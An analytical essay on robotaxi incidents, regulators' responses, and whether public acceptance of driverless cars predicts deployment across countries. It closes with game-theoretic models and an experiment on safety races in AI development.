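Japan's first Level 4 passenger service used electric carts that ran at up to 12 km/h on a path in Eiheiji, a small town in Fukui prefecture. On 29 October 2023 one of them touched a parked bicycle, but nobody was hurt. The operator suspended the service that day, and investigators traced the contact to image-recognition software that had failed to identify the bicycle. The carts didn't carry passengers again until 16 March 2024, 139 days later.

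### Did the accepting country respond more mildly?

The table lists the cases by date.

| Case | Harm | Days until official response | Who had to stop | How wide | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, March 2018 | 1 death | 8 | Uber | Testing in Arizona | No end date; Uber never returned |
| Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | 1 serious injury | 22 | Cruise | Driverless cars in California | No end date; Cruise closed first |
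| Cart, Eiheiji, October 2023 | None | Operator stopped the same day | One service | One route | 139 days |
| Xiaomi SU7, Anhui, March 2025 | 3 deaths | 18 | No cars; all carmakers had to change advertising and testing | All of China | No end date |
| Waymo, school buses, from September 2025 | None reported | About 28 | Nobody | Fleet-wide software recall | – |
| Waymo, San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | None reported | No order | Waymo, by its own choice | One metropolitan area | About a day |
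| Waymo, Santa Monica, January 2026 | 1 minor injury | Within a week | Nobody | – | – |
| Apollo Go, Wuhan, March 2026 | None reported | 14 | Apollo Go in Wuhan; any company wanting new permits | City; all of China | About 4 months; about 3 months |
| Waymo, freeways, November 2026 | None reported | 6 | Waymo | Freeways in California | Until Waymo proves a fix |

The Wuhan failure is most comparable to the San Francisco power cut. In both, a fleet of robotaxis stalled in traffic, apparently because the cars depended on a remote connection or remote staff, and police or the company reported no injuries. Service resumed the next day in San Francisco but took four months to resume in Wuhan, and the whole Chinese industry went about three months without new permits. The prediction implies the opposite. San Francisco's failure did begin with a power cut outside Waymo's control, and Semafor's *China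 slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) calls it the less dramatic of the two, but these differences would need to have had a very large effect to explain such different responses.

China is also the only one of the three countries that restricted companies not involved in the failure. Arizona let Waymo keep operating after Uber's crash, and California did the same after Cruise's.

The prediction is more accurate about how the restrictions ended. Wuhan reopened to Apollo Go without any public explanation of the fault, whereas California requires Waymo to demonstrate a fix. Chinese passengers may have been willing to ride again without knowing what went wrong, or they may have wanted an explanation but had no way to insist on one. Uber's and Cruise's restrictions appear longest in the table partly because both companies gave up.

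Level 2 cars fit a more specific version of the prediction. No driver-assistance system had to be switched off after three people died in the Xiaomi crash, while an outage that apparently hurt nobody led to a freeze on expansion for every robotaxi company. The blame experiments by Awad and colleagues suggested that people might blame a machine less when a supervising driver had also failed. Another, more practical reason for the difference is that millions of people in China and the United States already own Level 2 cars, and disabling a feature they have paid for would anger them.

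Suspending Eiheiji's few slow self-driving carts inconveniences hardly anyone, so a cautious investigation of a scraped bicycle can take months. A long suspension there is therefore weak evidence of whether the Japanese public tolerates risk.

Differences within the United States are the bigger problem for the prediction. Over three years, the same Californian department ended one company's driverless service, let another's keep running after a fleet-wide stall, and then banned that second service from freeways although nobody had been hurt. American opinion can't have swung back and forth enough to explain these decisions. The cases are also all famous ones, so the list would miss minor failures that officials ignored, particularly in China, where censors can limit the spread of news about them.

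### Who could stop the cars

Legal authority explains how much territory each halt covered better than public opinion does. Three Chinese ministries can summon officials from every city with robotaxis and give them all the same instructions. In the United States, the states issue the permits, so Ducey could act only in Arizona and the DMV only in California. NHTSA covers the whole country, but it investigates defects and oversees recalls, and doesn't license robotaxi services. Spitler notes in *Rules of the Road* that its investigations can take months or longer, and that a company can keep operating as usual in the meantime.

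Self-driving companies can stop operating nationwide even when authority is divided among regulators. Cruise and Waymo both withdrew from places where no regulator had ordered them to stop. A company that kept driving in Texas after California had called its cars a hazard would look reckless if anyone then got hurt, and it would find it harder to regain permission to operate in California.

Officials' authority doesn't explain why they choose to use it. The ministries had the same powers in May 2025, when a Pony AI car caught fire in Beijing, and in August, when an Apollo Go car carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit in Chongqing. Reuters says nobody was hurt in either incident, just as in Wuhan. There is no report that permits stopped after either one.

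### Fear of disorder

Those two mishaps each involved one car, whereas the Wuhan outage blocked main roads across the city, filled social media with videos and forced police to rescue passengers. The outage was no more harmful, but Chinese officials had more reason to fear that kind of event because their superiors expect them above all to keep order.

An earlier freeze supports this reading. According to Bloomberg's April report, regulators stopped approvals for several months in late 2024 to calm people in Wuhan who had protested that Apollo Go would take taxi drivers' jobs. No car had failed, so a purely technical concern about safety can't explain that freeze.

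If officials are worried about disorder, broad public acceptance gives a robotaxi company little protection. Most residents of Wuhan may have liked the cars in 2024, but a fairly small group of angry people was enough to hold up permits across the country. Officials who want the industry to succeed might act sooner in a country where the public accepts the cars, because the companies could lose that goodwill after a second outage. Bloomberg describes China's government as weighing safety and resentment over AI-related job losses against its wish to compete with the United States.

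Public embarrassment may have played some part in California's response too. The DMV acted five days after the highway patrol incident and within days of the video circulating. But its stated reason was that the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, which endangered road workers regardless of the publicity.

### What regulators were told, and when

Cruise's conduct toward regulators helps explain how they treated it. The DMV knew on 3 October 2023 that a Cruise car had hit a pedestrian, but it left the company's permits in place. It suspended them only after it had seen video of the car dragging the pedestrian and concluded that Cruise had misled it. Regulators depend on companies for most of the evidence about a crash, so withholding a video casts doubt on everything else a company has reported.

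It is unclear from the timeline how much the dragging and Cruise's omission each contributed to the suspension, because the DMV discovered them together. Cruise might have lost its permit for driving off with a person underneath its car even if it had volunteered the footage. Waymo kept its permits after its Santa Monica crash and says it contacted NHTSA itself that day, but the comparison is imperfect because the child's injuries were minor.

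Concealment doesn't generally explain how governments responded. Arizona expelled Uber after the Tempe crash even though nobody accused the company of hiding it. In Wuhan, neither Baidu nor the ministries have published the cause of the failure, but Baidu may have told the ministries everything.

### One fault in every car

Robotaxis in the same fleet run the same software, so a mistake by one is evidence that the others could make it too, whereas a human taxi driver who ignores a stop sign gives the police no reason to suspect the city's other drivers. Because the software is shared, Waymo's recalls cover thousands of cars after an incident involving one.

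Shared software also limits what a regulator can learn from an average crash rate. In a city with 1,000 robotaxis, each might break down on one evening in 1,000. If the breakdowns are independent, about one car stops each evening and a tow truck deals with it. If a single fault instead stops all 1,000 cars together once every 1,000 evenings (just under three years), the average is still one breakdown per evening, but on the evening of the fault the main roads are blocked and ambulances can't get through. The acceptance rule *m* ≤ *h*/*k* treats the two fleets as equally safe because it compares only average rates. A regulator could reasonably accept the first fleet and reject the second with the same risk tolerance.

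This explains the decision to stop Apollo Go in Wuhan and the DMV's reaction when three Waymos entered the same closure on one night. It is a weaker reason for freezing permits for Pony AI and WeRide, which run their own software, though regulators may have suspected that these companies' cars similarly depended on remote connections. A draft of the mandatory national standard, finished in June 2026, requires a car to handle a lost connection safely without help from remote staff.

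Faults shared across a company's cars don't automatically lead to a ban either. Waymo's cars made the same school-bus mistake in Atlanta and Austin, and NHTSA accepted a software update. But in the freeway case, the DMV banned the cars after one round of corrections had already failed. Regulators seem more willing to trust a company's first fix than its second. The school-bus inquiry will test whether this holds for federal regulators, though if NHTSA finds that the 2025 fix failed, the most obvious remedy is another recall.

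## Whether accepting publics get faster deployment

Bans and freezes show how governments react when something goes wrong. If the argument is right, over a longer period countries with accepting publics will also get robotaxis earlier and in larger numbers. The usual measures of deployment are the date of the first paid driverless ride, the number of cities served, fleet size and weekly rides.

### Counting cars and rides

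The United States was first. Waymo began charging passengers near Phoenix in December 2018, mostly with a safety driver on board, and opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020. Baidu got permission to charge for driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. WeRide and Uber started a paid driverless service in Abu Dhabi in November 2025.

City counts are harder to compare because companies count different things. Waymo operates in 15 American cities, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that Baidu's Apollo Go had a "footprint" in 30 cities by October, but that includes London and Hong Kong, where it is only testing. WeRide is in more than 60 cities across 13 countries, according to FintecDaily, but that figure may include its self-driving buses and street sweepers.

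Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). Its target for the end of 2026 is 8,000 (第一财经, *Waymo拟利用50亿美元融资将自动驾驶车队规模扩至原来5倍*, 2026), which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. The recalls it filed in mid-November covered only 4,488 cars. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aims to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its quarterly results (小马智行, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026). WeRide had more than 1,800 at the end of July.

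So Pony AI and WeRide together have about as many robotaxis as Waymo, not counting Baidu's. But some of their cars are abroad, and China has four times as many people as the United States. Waymo alone has about 12 cars per million Americans. China would have fewer than five per million people even if every Pony and WeRide car were there and Baidu had another 2,000.

Waymo was already providing more than 400,000 rides a week in February. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculated from state regulator data that it gave about 357,000 a week in California alone in September. As a rough comparison by distance, Baidu's Apollo Go cars drove about 21 million miles (34 million km) worldwide in the third quarter, while Waymo's drove 33.3 million miles in California. It was a bad quarter for Apollo Go, which didn't reopen to customers in Wuhan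 until August.

| Place | Furthest stage reached | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Paid driverless rides | 15 Waymo cities; about 4,000 cars |
| China | Paid driverless rides | Pony AI 2,768 cars and WeRide over 1,800, some of them abroad; Baidu's come on top |
| Gulf states | Paid driverless rides in Abu Dhabi and Dubai | Apollo Go doubled its Dubai fleet in the third quarter of 2026 |
| European Union | Paid rides in Zagreb, driverless only for invited passengers | A few thousand rides from April to October 2026 |
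| United Kingdom | Road tests | Waymo and Apollo Go in London, Pony AI in Manchester |
| Singapore | Shuttles on fixed routes | Waymo has announced plans to enter |
| South Korea | Robotaxis in Seoul with a safety driver | Began at night in one district in 2024 |
| Japan | Level 4 vehicles on fixed routes | Waymo plans to enter Tokyo |

*Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion* (Browning, 2026) reports the Singapore plan. Zagreb's service began in April 2026 and had provided a few thousand rides by the end of October, or at most a few hundred a week. The EU's first driverless rides for passengers came in September, about ten months after Abu Dhabi's paid service opened, and the EU still has very few weekly rides.

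### Nine countries in order

Spearman's correlation, written *ρ*, measures how well two rankings of the same things agree. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. If accepting publics get robotaxis sooner, *ρ* should be clearly positive.

The table uses the Ipsos question about feeling safe in a self-driving car, scored as the share who agree minus the share who disagree. Politicians quote the Ipsos question about AI's benefits, but the one about self-driving cars is more relevant here. The table then ranks countries by the stage their robotaxis have reached, and tied countries each get the average of the places they occupy. The United States and China share first and second place, so each gets 1.5. Singapore, South Korea and Japan carry passengers on fixed routes or with a safety driver. Britain and Germany are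 mainly testing, and India and Indonesia have no robotaxi service of any size.

| Country | Ipsos score, late 2025 | Rank by acceptance | Rank by stage | Difference *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | +47 | 1 | 8.5 | −7.5 | 56.25 |
| China | +39 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Indonesia | +38 | 3 | 8.5 | −5.5 | 30.25 |
| Singapore | estimated place | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| South Korea | +9 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
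| Japan | −4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | −21 | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| United States | −25 | 8 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 42.25 |
| United Kingdom | −28 | 9 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

The squared differences add up to 140.5. The textbook shortcut, 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), gives −0.17, but it assumes that no countries are tied. The version that allows for ties is

*ρ* = (*A* + *B* − Σ*d*²) / (2√(*AB*))

Here *A* is the spread of the acceptance ranks, (*n*³ − *n*)/12, which is 60 for nine countries. *B* is the spread of the stage ranks. Each group of *t* tied countries reduces it by (*t*³ − *t*)/12, so the three pairs take off 0.5 each and the group of three takes off 2, leaving 56.5. Then

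*ρ* = (60 + 56.5 − 140.5) / (2√3390) = −24/116.4 ≈ −0.21

Singapore's rank is a guess based on its general attitude to AI, which Stanford HAI describes as among the most optimistic, along with Indonesia's. The guess hardly matters, because *ρ* stays between −0.09 and −0.25 wherever Singapore is ranked. On the benefits question, China scored above India in 2026, and the United States scored just above Germany. Swapping the two countries within each of these pairs, and leaving the other five countries where they are, makes *ρ* exactly zero.

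None of these versions shows the predicted pattern, but nine countries are too few to rule it out. At this sample size, *ρ* has to reach about 0.7 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A rough 95 percent interval around −0.21 runs from −0.77 to 0.53, so a fairly strong positive relationship is still possible.

The result also depends heavily on three countries. Without India and Indonesia, *ρ* rises to 0.47. Without the United States as well, it rises to 0.93, so the remaining six countries alone would appear to support the argument strongly. Dropping countries because they don't fit would be cheating, but differences between these three and the other six may help explain the result.

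### A sceptical leader and two keen latecomers

National opinion may be the wrong thing to measure in the United States, because Waymo only needed permission from Arizona and California. It could start in the friendlier state while the other was still deciding. About two thirds of its fleet is still in the San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix areas, based on figures in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). People elsewhere could strongly dislike driverless cars without affecting deployment in those areas.

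That only partly supports the argument, which still requires people in Arizona and California to have been more accepting than other Americans *before* the cars arrived. San Francisco's early reception of robotaxis was hostile.

In December 2023, India's transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said he would never allow driverless cars into the country because they would take drivers' jobs. The Indian public's comfort with the technology did not change his position, which was about jobs rather than safety. Even without such opposition, robotaxi firms have better markets than Indonesia, where drivers' wages are low, motorcycles fill the streets, and no local company has the technology.

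### Money, wages and home-grown companies

Low wages alone could keep robotaxis out of a country whose public accepts them. If the self-driving equipment and remote staff added $20,000 a year to the cost of running a taxi, and the car replaced two full-time drivers, the company would save money only where each driver earned more than $10,000 a year. It would save $40,000 a year on each car where drivers earned $30,000, but lose $12,000 where they earned $4,000.

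Chinese drivers earn far less than American ones, so by this reasoning China should be a hard market. The companies have responded by making the cars cheaper and looking for higher fares. Pony AI cut the parts cost of its latest self-driving kit by 70 percent, FintecDaily reports, and says insuring one of the new cars costs about 40 percent as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver. It also says its European expansion concentrates on high-fare cities. WeRide earned 45.7 percent of its third-quarter revenue abroad, according to 东方财富网's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026).

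Robotaxi companies also need investors who will accept years of losses. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October. The Alphabet division that contains it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Pony AI's operating loss for the same quarter was $68.7 million, about a thirtieth as much, although Alphabet's division also includes other businesses. American investors have funded robotaxis even though most Americans say they wouldn't feel comfortable using them.

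California offers a small test of whether regulation limits deployment, and in the third quarter of 2026 it doesn't seem to have been the main limit on Waymo's growth. The state let Waymo expand across 18 counties in August, and the area the company reports on more than tripled, but its Californian rides fell by 3 percent that quarter. The share of its miles driven without a passenger rose to 47.9 percent, from 41.1 percent the quarter before. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand. However, Waymo had also kept its cars off the freeways until late July, some of the empty driving may have been preparation for new areas, and September was a record month.

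Domestic developers also matter. Waymo, Baidu, Pony AI and WeRide all began operating in countries where they had engineers, government contacts and test tracks. In Europe, BMW, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz have struggled to launch robotaxi fleets (Euronews, *Unternehmen stoßen auf Hürden beim Robotaxi-Start in Europa*, 2026). Germany has had a law permitting Level 4 cars in approved areas since 2021, so a missing law isn't the reason. The EU's first commercial service started in Zagreb, perhaps because Verne, a Croatian robotaxi company that uses Pony AI's technology, is based there. Pony AI and Uber now plan more than 2,000 robotaxis in five European cities (杨, *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*, 2026).

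The Gulf is the best evidence that a country can deploy driverless cars early without a developer of its own. Abu Dhabi and Dubai imported Chinese systems and had paid driverless rides before any city in Europe. The United Arab Emirates also had one of the most accepting publics in Gallup's 2021 poll, so it fits the original argument that accepting publics get faster deployment. But its rulers are rich, want the technology and don't face elections, and any of those could have been enough to bring about early deployment.

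Good public transport is a weaker explanation. It should make robotaxis less appealing in Singapore, Tokyo and Seoul, where a train is often quicker than a car. But Shenzhen and Guangzhou also have huge metro systems, and they are among China's main robotaxi cities.

Safety-driver requirements may affect the speed of deployment more than any other single rule, because a company that has to pay someone to sit in every car saves no wages and has little reason to buy thousands of cars. But a nervous public could be the reason the requirement exists. If so, a statistical comparison that controlled for the requirement would remove part of the effect of public opinion it was meant to measure. Controlling for wages, capital and market size causes less of this problem, because public opinion about driverless cars doesn't determine them.

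### The case for controlled trial and error

Liu Jin, a professor of accounting and finance at the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, and two co-authors used robotaxis as a case study in *监管如何影响AI发展* ("How regulation affects AI development"), an essay published by Caixin (财新网) in July 2026. They argue that the country that first builds an institutional capacity for trial and error, while keeping basic risks under control, is more likely to take the initiative in the next round of AI competition.

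They begin by observing that the United States and China are far ahead in AI, while Europe and Japan have strong research but no industry of similar size. They attribute this partly to market size. Developing AI has very high fixed costs, which a company can recover only if it has many users. American and Chinese companies can test and improve a product at home under fairly uniform rules before going abroad. Europe is nominally a single market, but a start-up that wants to operate across the EU often has to deal with more than 20 sets of rules.

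The point about fixed costs is sound, but the point about uniform rules doesn't fit robotaxis well. American states license the cars separately, and Chinese companies need permission city by city. The American patchwork probably helped companies at first, since they needed only one willing state to start. It raises costs later, when a company with a working product wants to operate nationwide.

Liu and co-authors' central claim also differs from the argument about risk-tolerant publics, because a country with a nervous public could run this sort of trial and error. Its government would organise the process through limited permits, reporting duties and the power to stop a fleet, and might find this easier to defend than allowing general deployment. California has done roughly this for years, with separate permits for each stage of testing and deployment.

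It is hard to test whether the advantage comes from starting early, because the two countries that started earliest also have the largest markets and the most capital. Small countries that started early would be better test cases. The Emirates got a robotaxi service early, but the cars run Chinese software, so for now the early start has made the country a buyer of the technology. Starting early can also lose money, as it did for General Motors, which lost billions on Cruise.

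### Trust, income and AI at work

Evidence on AI use outside cars is similarly split between attitudes and circumstances. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, more than 80 percent of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work, and trust in AI was similarly high. In most North American and European countries, about half used it regularly and 40 to 48 percent trusted it. But Stanford HAI also reports that adoption across whole populations rises strongly with income per head, which is nearly the opposite pattern.

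Both findings can be true because they describe different people. The survey reached employees who were online. In Nigeria these were disproportionately urban and educated, and farmers or market traders without a computer were unlikely to be included. Suppose that in a poorer country 25 percent of adults have jobs like those in the survey and 80 percent of those workers use AI, which is 20 percent of all adults. In a richer country, 70 percent of adults have such jobs and only half of them use AI, which is 35 percent of all adults. The richer country then ranks higher in the population figures even though the poorer one ranks higher in the workplace survey.

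Controlling for age and education, as the Melbourne team did, can't make up for missing answers from people the survey never reached. The answers are also self-reported, and "regular" use may mean different things to different people. Differences in employer support could also explain part of the workplace gap. In India, around 85 to 90 percent of employees said their organisation supported AI strategy, training and governance, while employees in Japan and South Korea reported some of the lowest support for training.

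Trust may well make people quicker to use AI once they have a suitable job, a device and an employer who encourages it, but income largely determines how many people have those things. Robotaxis seem to follow the same pattern, which makes India's last place in the deployment ranking less surprising. The link between attitudes and deployment would then be easiest to find among countries of similar wealth. Leaving out India and Indonesia raises *ρ* from −0.21 to 0.47, which is consistent with this, but seven countries are too few to rely on.

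### Whether the cars win people over

Having robotaxis on their streets could also make people more comfortable with them. Pew's comparison of riders with other people can't settle this, because people who were already comfortable may be more likely to ride. Liu's field experiment can't settle it either, because its cars were only partly automated.

*Perceptions and expectations of autonomous vehicles* (Penmetsa and colleagues, 2019) used a 2017 survey of people in Pittsburgh, where Uber was then testing self-driving cars. Respondents who had encountered one on the street expected larger safety benefits than those who had not. This is better evidence than a comparison of riders and non-riders, because pedestrians and cyclists have less choice about meeting a self-driving car than riders have about taking one. However, people who live or cycle near a test area may differ from other residents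 in other ways.

San Francisco offers a rough before-and-after comparison. GrowSF, a tech-friendly local political group, found 44 percent of voters in favour of driverless cars in September 2023 and 67 percent in July 2025. Between those dates, Waymo opened its service to everyone in the city. Nationally, the share of drivers who told AAA they were afraid of self-driving cars fell from 68 percent in early 2023 to 61 percent in early 2025. If the 7-point national change would have happened in San Francisco anyway, local experience could account for the remaining 16 or so points of the city's 23-point rise.

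That subtraction is crude because the two polls asked different questions. Starting in 2023 also exaggerates the effect, because San Franciscans were arguing that summer about Cruise cars that had blocked fire engines, and by 2025 Cruise no longer operated there. Some of the change may be relief at having a better company on the streets. That is still a response to experience, but to how well the cars drive rather than to seeing more of them.

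Waymo opened to the public in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September 2026, which made a cleaner test possible. Researchers who polled those cities and several similar ones beforehand, and again a year later, could compare how opinion changed in each group. The change in the other cities would show how much opinion had moved because of national news.

Familiarity with robotaxis doesn't make everyone more accepting of them. The Wuhan taxi drivers who protested in 2024 had seen more robotaxis than almost anyone in the world, and had learned that the cars were taking their customers. A citywide survey could show rising comfort with robotaxis even as the people most likely to organise against them became angrier.

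Exposure also can't explain Indonesia's shift, the largest in the international polls, because the country had no robotaxi service between the two surveys. Differences between the polls may account for much of that shift, but they could account for much of the Chinese change too. In the United States, AAA found that 63 percent of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars in late 2017 and 61 percent in early 2025, although Waymo had grown from a small experiment to hundreds of thousands of rides a week. Only 5 percent of Americans had ridden in a driverless car by early 2026, so a service that improves opinion in San Francisco may have very little effect on opinion in Ohio.

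If exposure greatly increased acceptance across whole countries, acceptance and deployment would be correlated even where officials ignored public opinion. The lack of a correlation across the nine countries is therefore a bigger problem for the argument, because either exposure or officials' response to opinion could have produced a positive one.

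## How one country's tolerance could lower another's standards

Public opinion seems to explain little about which countries got robotaxis first, but a country's lead, whatever its cause, might still push governments elsewhere to weaken their safety rules. Whether a cautious government does so depends on how much it loses by trailing, how much looser rules would speed up deployment, and how much its public minds accidents.

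### A game with two countries

The numbers in this game are invented for illustration. Country A has a tolerant public and country B a cautious one. Each government chooses strict or loose safety rules for driverless cars. With equal rules, the two countries share the market and each gets a payoff of 5. If only one has loose rules, its companies take most of the business, so it gets 10 and the other gets −3. Loose rules also cause accidents, which lower the payoff by 2 in A and by 6 in B. B's loss could be larger even if its cars crash no more often than A's, because its public may mind the same crashes more.

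| | B strict | B loose |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −3, B gets 4 |
| **A loose** | A gets 8, B gets −3 | A gets 3, B gets −1 |

A does better with loose rules whatever B does. It gets 8 instead of 5 if B is strict, and 3 instead of −3 if B is loose. B would keep strict rules if A did, because it would get 5 instead of 4. But because A chooses loose rules, B gets −3 by staying strict and −1 by loosening, so it loosens too, even though its public is as cautious as it was at the start. A ends up with 3 and B with −1, although shared strict rules would have given each of them 5.

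Changing one number at a time shows how easily the race disappears.

| Change | A chooses | B chooses | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Loose | Loose | 3, −1 |
| Trailing costs nothing (0 in place of −3) | Loose | Strict | 8, 0 |
| Loose rules barely help (6 for the sole loose country, 4 for its rival) | Strict | Strict | 5, 5 |
| B minds accidents even more (9 in place of 6) | Loose | Strict | 8, −3 |
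| A minds accidents as much as B does (6 in place of 2) | Same as B | Same as A | 5, 5 or −1, −1 |

In the last row, each country wants strict rules if the other has them and loose rules if it doesn't, so the result depends on whether they trust each other. In the original game, A's tolerance makes it impossible for both countries to settle on strict rules. An accident cost of more than 5 makes A cautious too, and both can then keep strict rules because neither gains by loosening its own.

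A's tolerance leads B to loosen its rules only if B's own accident cost is between 5 and 8. Below 5, B would loosen them even if A were strict. Above 8, B would rather trail A than accept the accidents. A tolerant rival is therefore most likely to sway moderately cautious countries, and the most cautious ones should keep their rules strict.

A race to the bottom thus requires that loose rules bring a real commercial or military advantage and that falling behind does harm. One country must be tolerant enough of accidents to loosen its rules first, and the other must be less worried about accidents than about falling behind. The countries must also be unable to enforce an agreement. Both would gain from a treaty on strict rules, but A could get a payoff of 8 by breaking it while B still complied.

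Whether A gains from loosening its rules depends on how quickly B responds. Suppose the payoffs are yearly and B copies A's looser rules after a delay. A gets 8 a year until B follows and 3 a year afterwards. Over ten years, A beats the 50 it would get if both countries kept strict rules only if B takes more than four years to respond. If A expects a quicker response, it should keep its rules strict.

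Mutual restraint only works if each side can see what the other is doing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) analyses firms developing a technology that could cause a common disaster. When the danger is high relative to profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. When firms can't monitor one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, each carrying on in the hope that the others will give up first. Governments can track new robotaxi rules in other countries fairly easily because the rules are public, but the safety work inside a foreign AI laboratory is much harder to observe.

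### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The teams do not differ in their tolerance for risk. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

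A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all teams have chosen the same *s* and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra chance of winning is worth the difference, *se*. The cost is the added danger in races the team would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the two balance:

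*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 1, *s* is one half, so the race has an even chance of ending in disaster. Halving the enmity raises *s* to 1 and removes the danger. The table applies the paper's formulas to a few cases, including those where teams know more.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Importance of capability *μ* | Disaster if no one knows capabilities | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
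|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

When *μ* is higher, capability counts for more in the race and cutting corners on safety helps a team less, which always lowers the danger. Adding teams usually raises the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that when an industry fragments, a fixed pool of resources shifts toward speed.

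Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk of disaster is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses *s* = 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

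Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, traced part of this result to the assumption that the highest score always wins. They allowed for luck by adding a parameter for how decisive a lead is. When this parameter is 1, a state that is 0.5 ahead wins about 62 percent of the time, and when it is 10, the same lead wins more than 99 percent of the time. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Unless a race is very decisive, it is safer when states know one another's capabilities than when each knows only its own, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less.

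Both models assume a race that ends when one competitor wins. Competition over robotaxis has no such end, since Pony AI could still open in Zagreb after Waymo had opened in Phoenix. Competition over frontier AI might have one if the first country to build a sufficiently capable system could use it to stay ahead, but that assumption is disputed.

All the players in both models also mind a disaster equally, so the models can't show whether a tolerant country lowers a cautious one's standards. They do show that a race can happen without any difference in tolerance. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that identical teams could reach the dangerous outcome gradually, as each cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others.

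### The country that is behind

In those models, states choose a safety level once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, instead lets them wait until they understand the technology better. Two states move through three levels of knowledge, with a fixed chance of moving up in each period. At any time, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At the second level, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning the race but is more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At the third level, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger.

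The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 in a disaster. Stafford and colleagues assume that *e* is below 1, so losing is always better than a disaster. If the race never ends, both states take a small loss, less than *e*.

The trailing state waits when enmity is moderate or its technology is too weak to win. When enmity is high and its technology has a decent chance of working, it gambles on a version it barely understands. The danger then falls if the trailing state catches up, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a close race with public capabilities is the most dangerous kind, because a leader with a rival close behind cannot wait for safer technology.

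This result is more worrying for a cautious country than that of the two-country game, where B only copied A's rules. If B's companies also have weaker technology, B could have to take *more* risk than A to match A's performance.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one of their numerical examples, with enmity at 0.3, the laggard holds off on deploying its most powerful version when that version has a slightly more than 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. When the chance is slightly below 17 percent, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage. A small safety improvement that crosses this threshold therefore makes the race more dangerous overall, even though each deployment is safer. Larger improvements eventually reduce the danger again. They found that lowering enmity, by contrast, never increased the danger.

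### Playing the race with real people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs and chose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step, while Unsafe moved a player forward by 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. But each Unsafe choice raised that player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

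The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent. Players' willingness to take risks, measured with a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

Among 338 players, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high when the opponent had just chosen it, according to the two fullest statistical models. The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this difference was only just significant in one model (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113).

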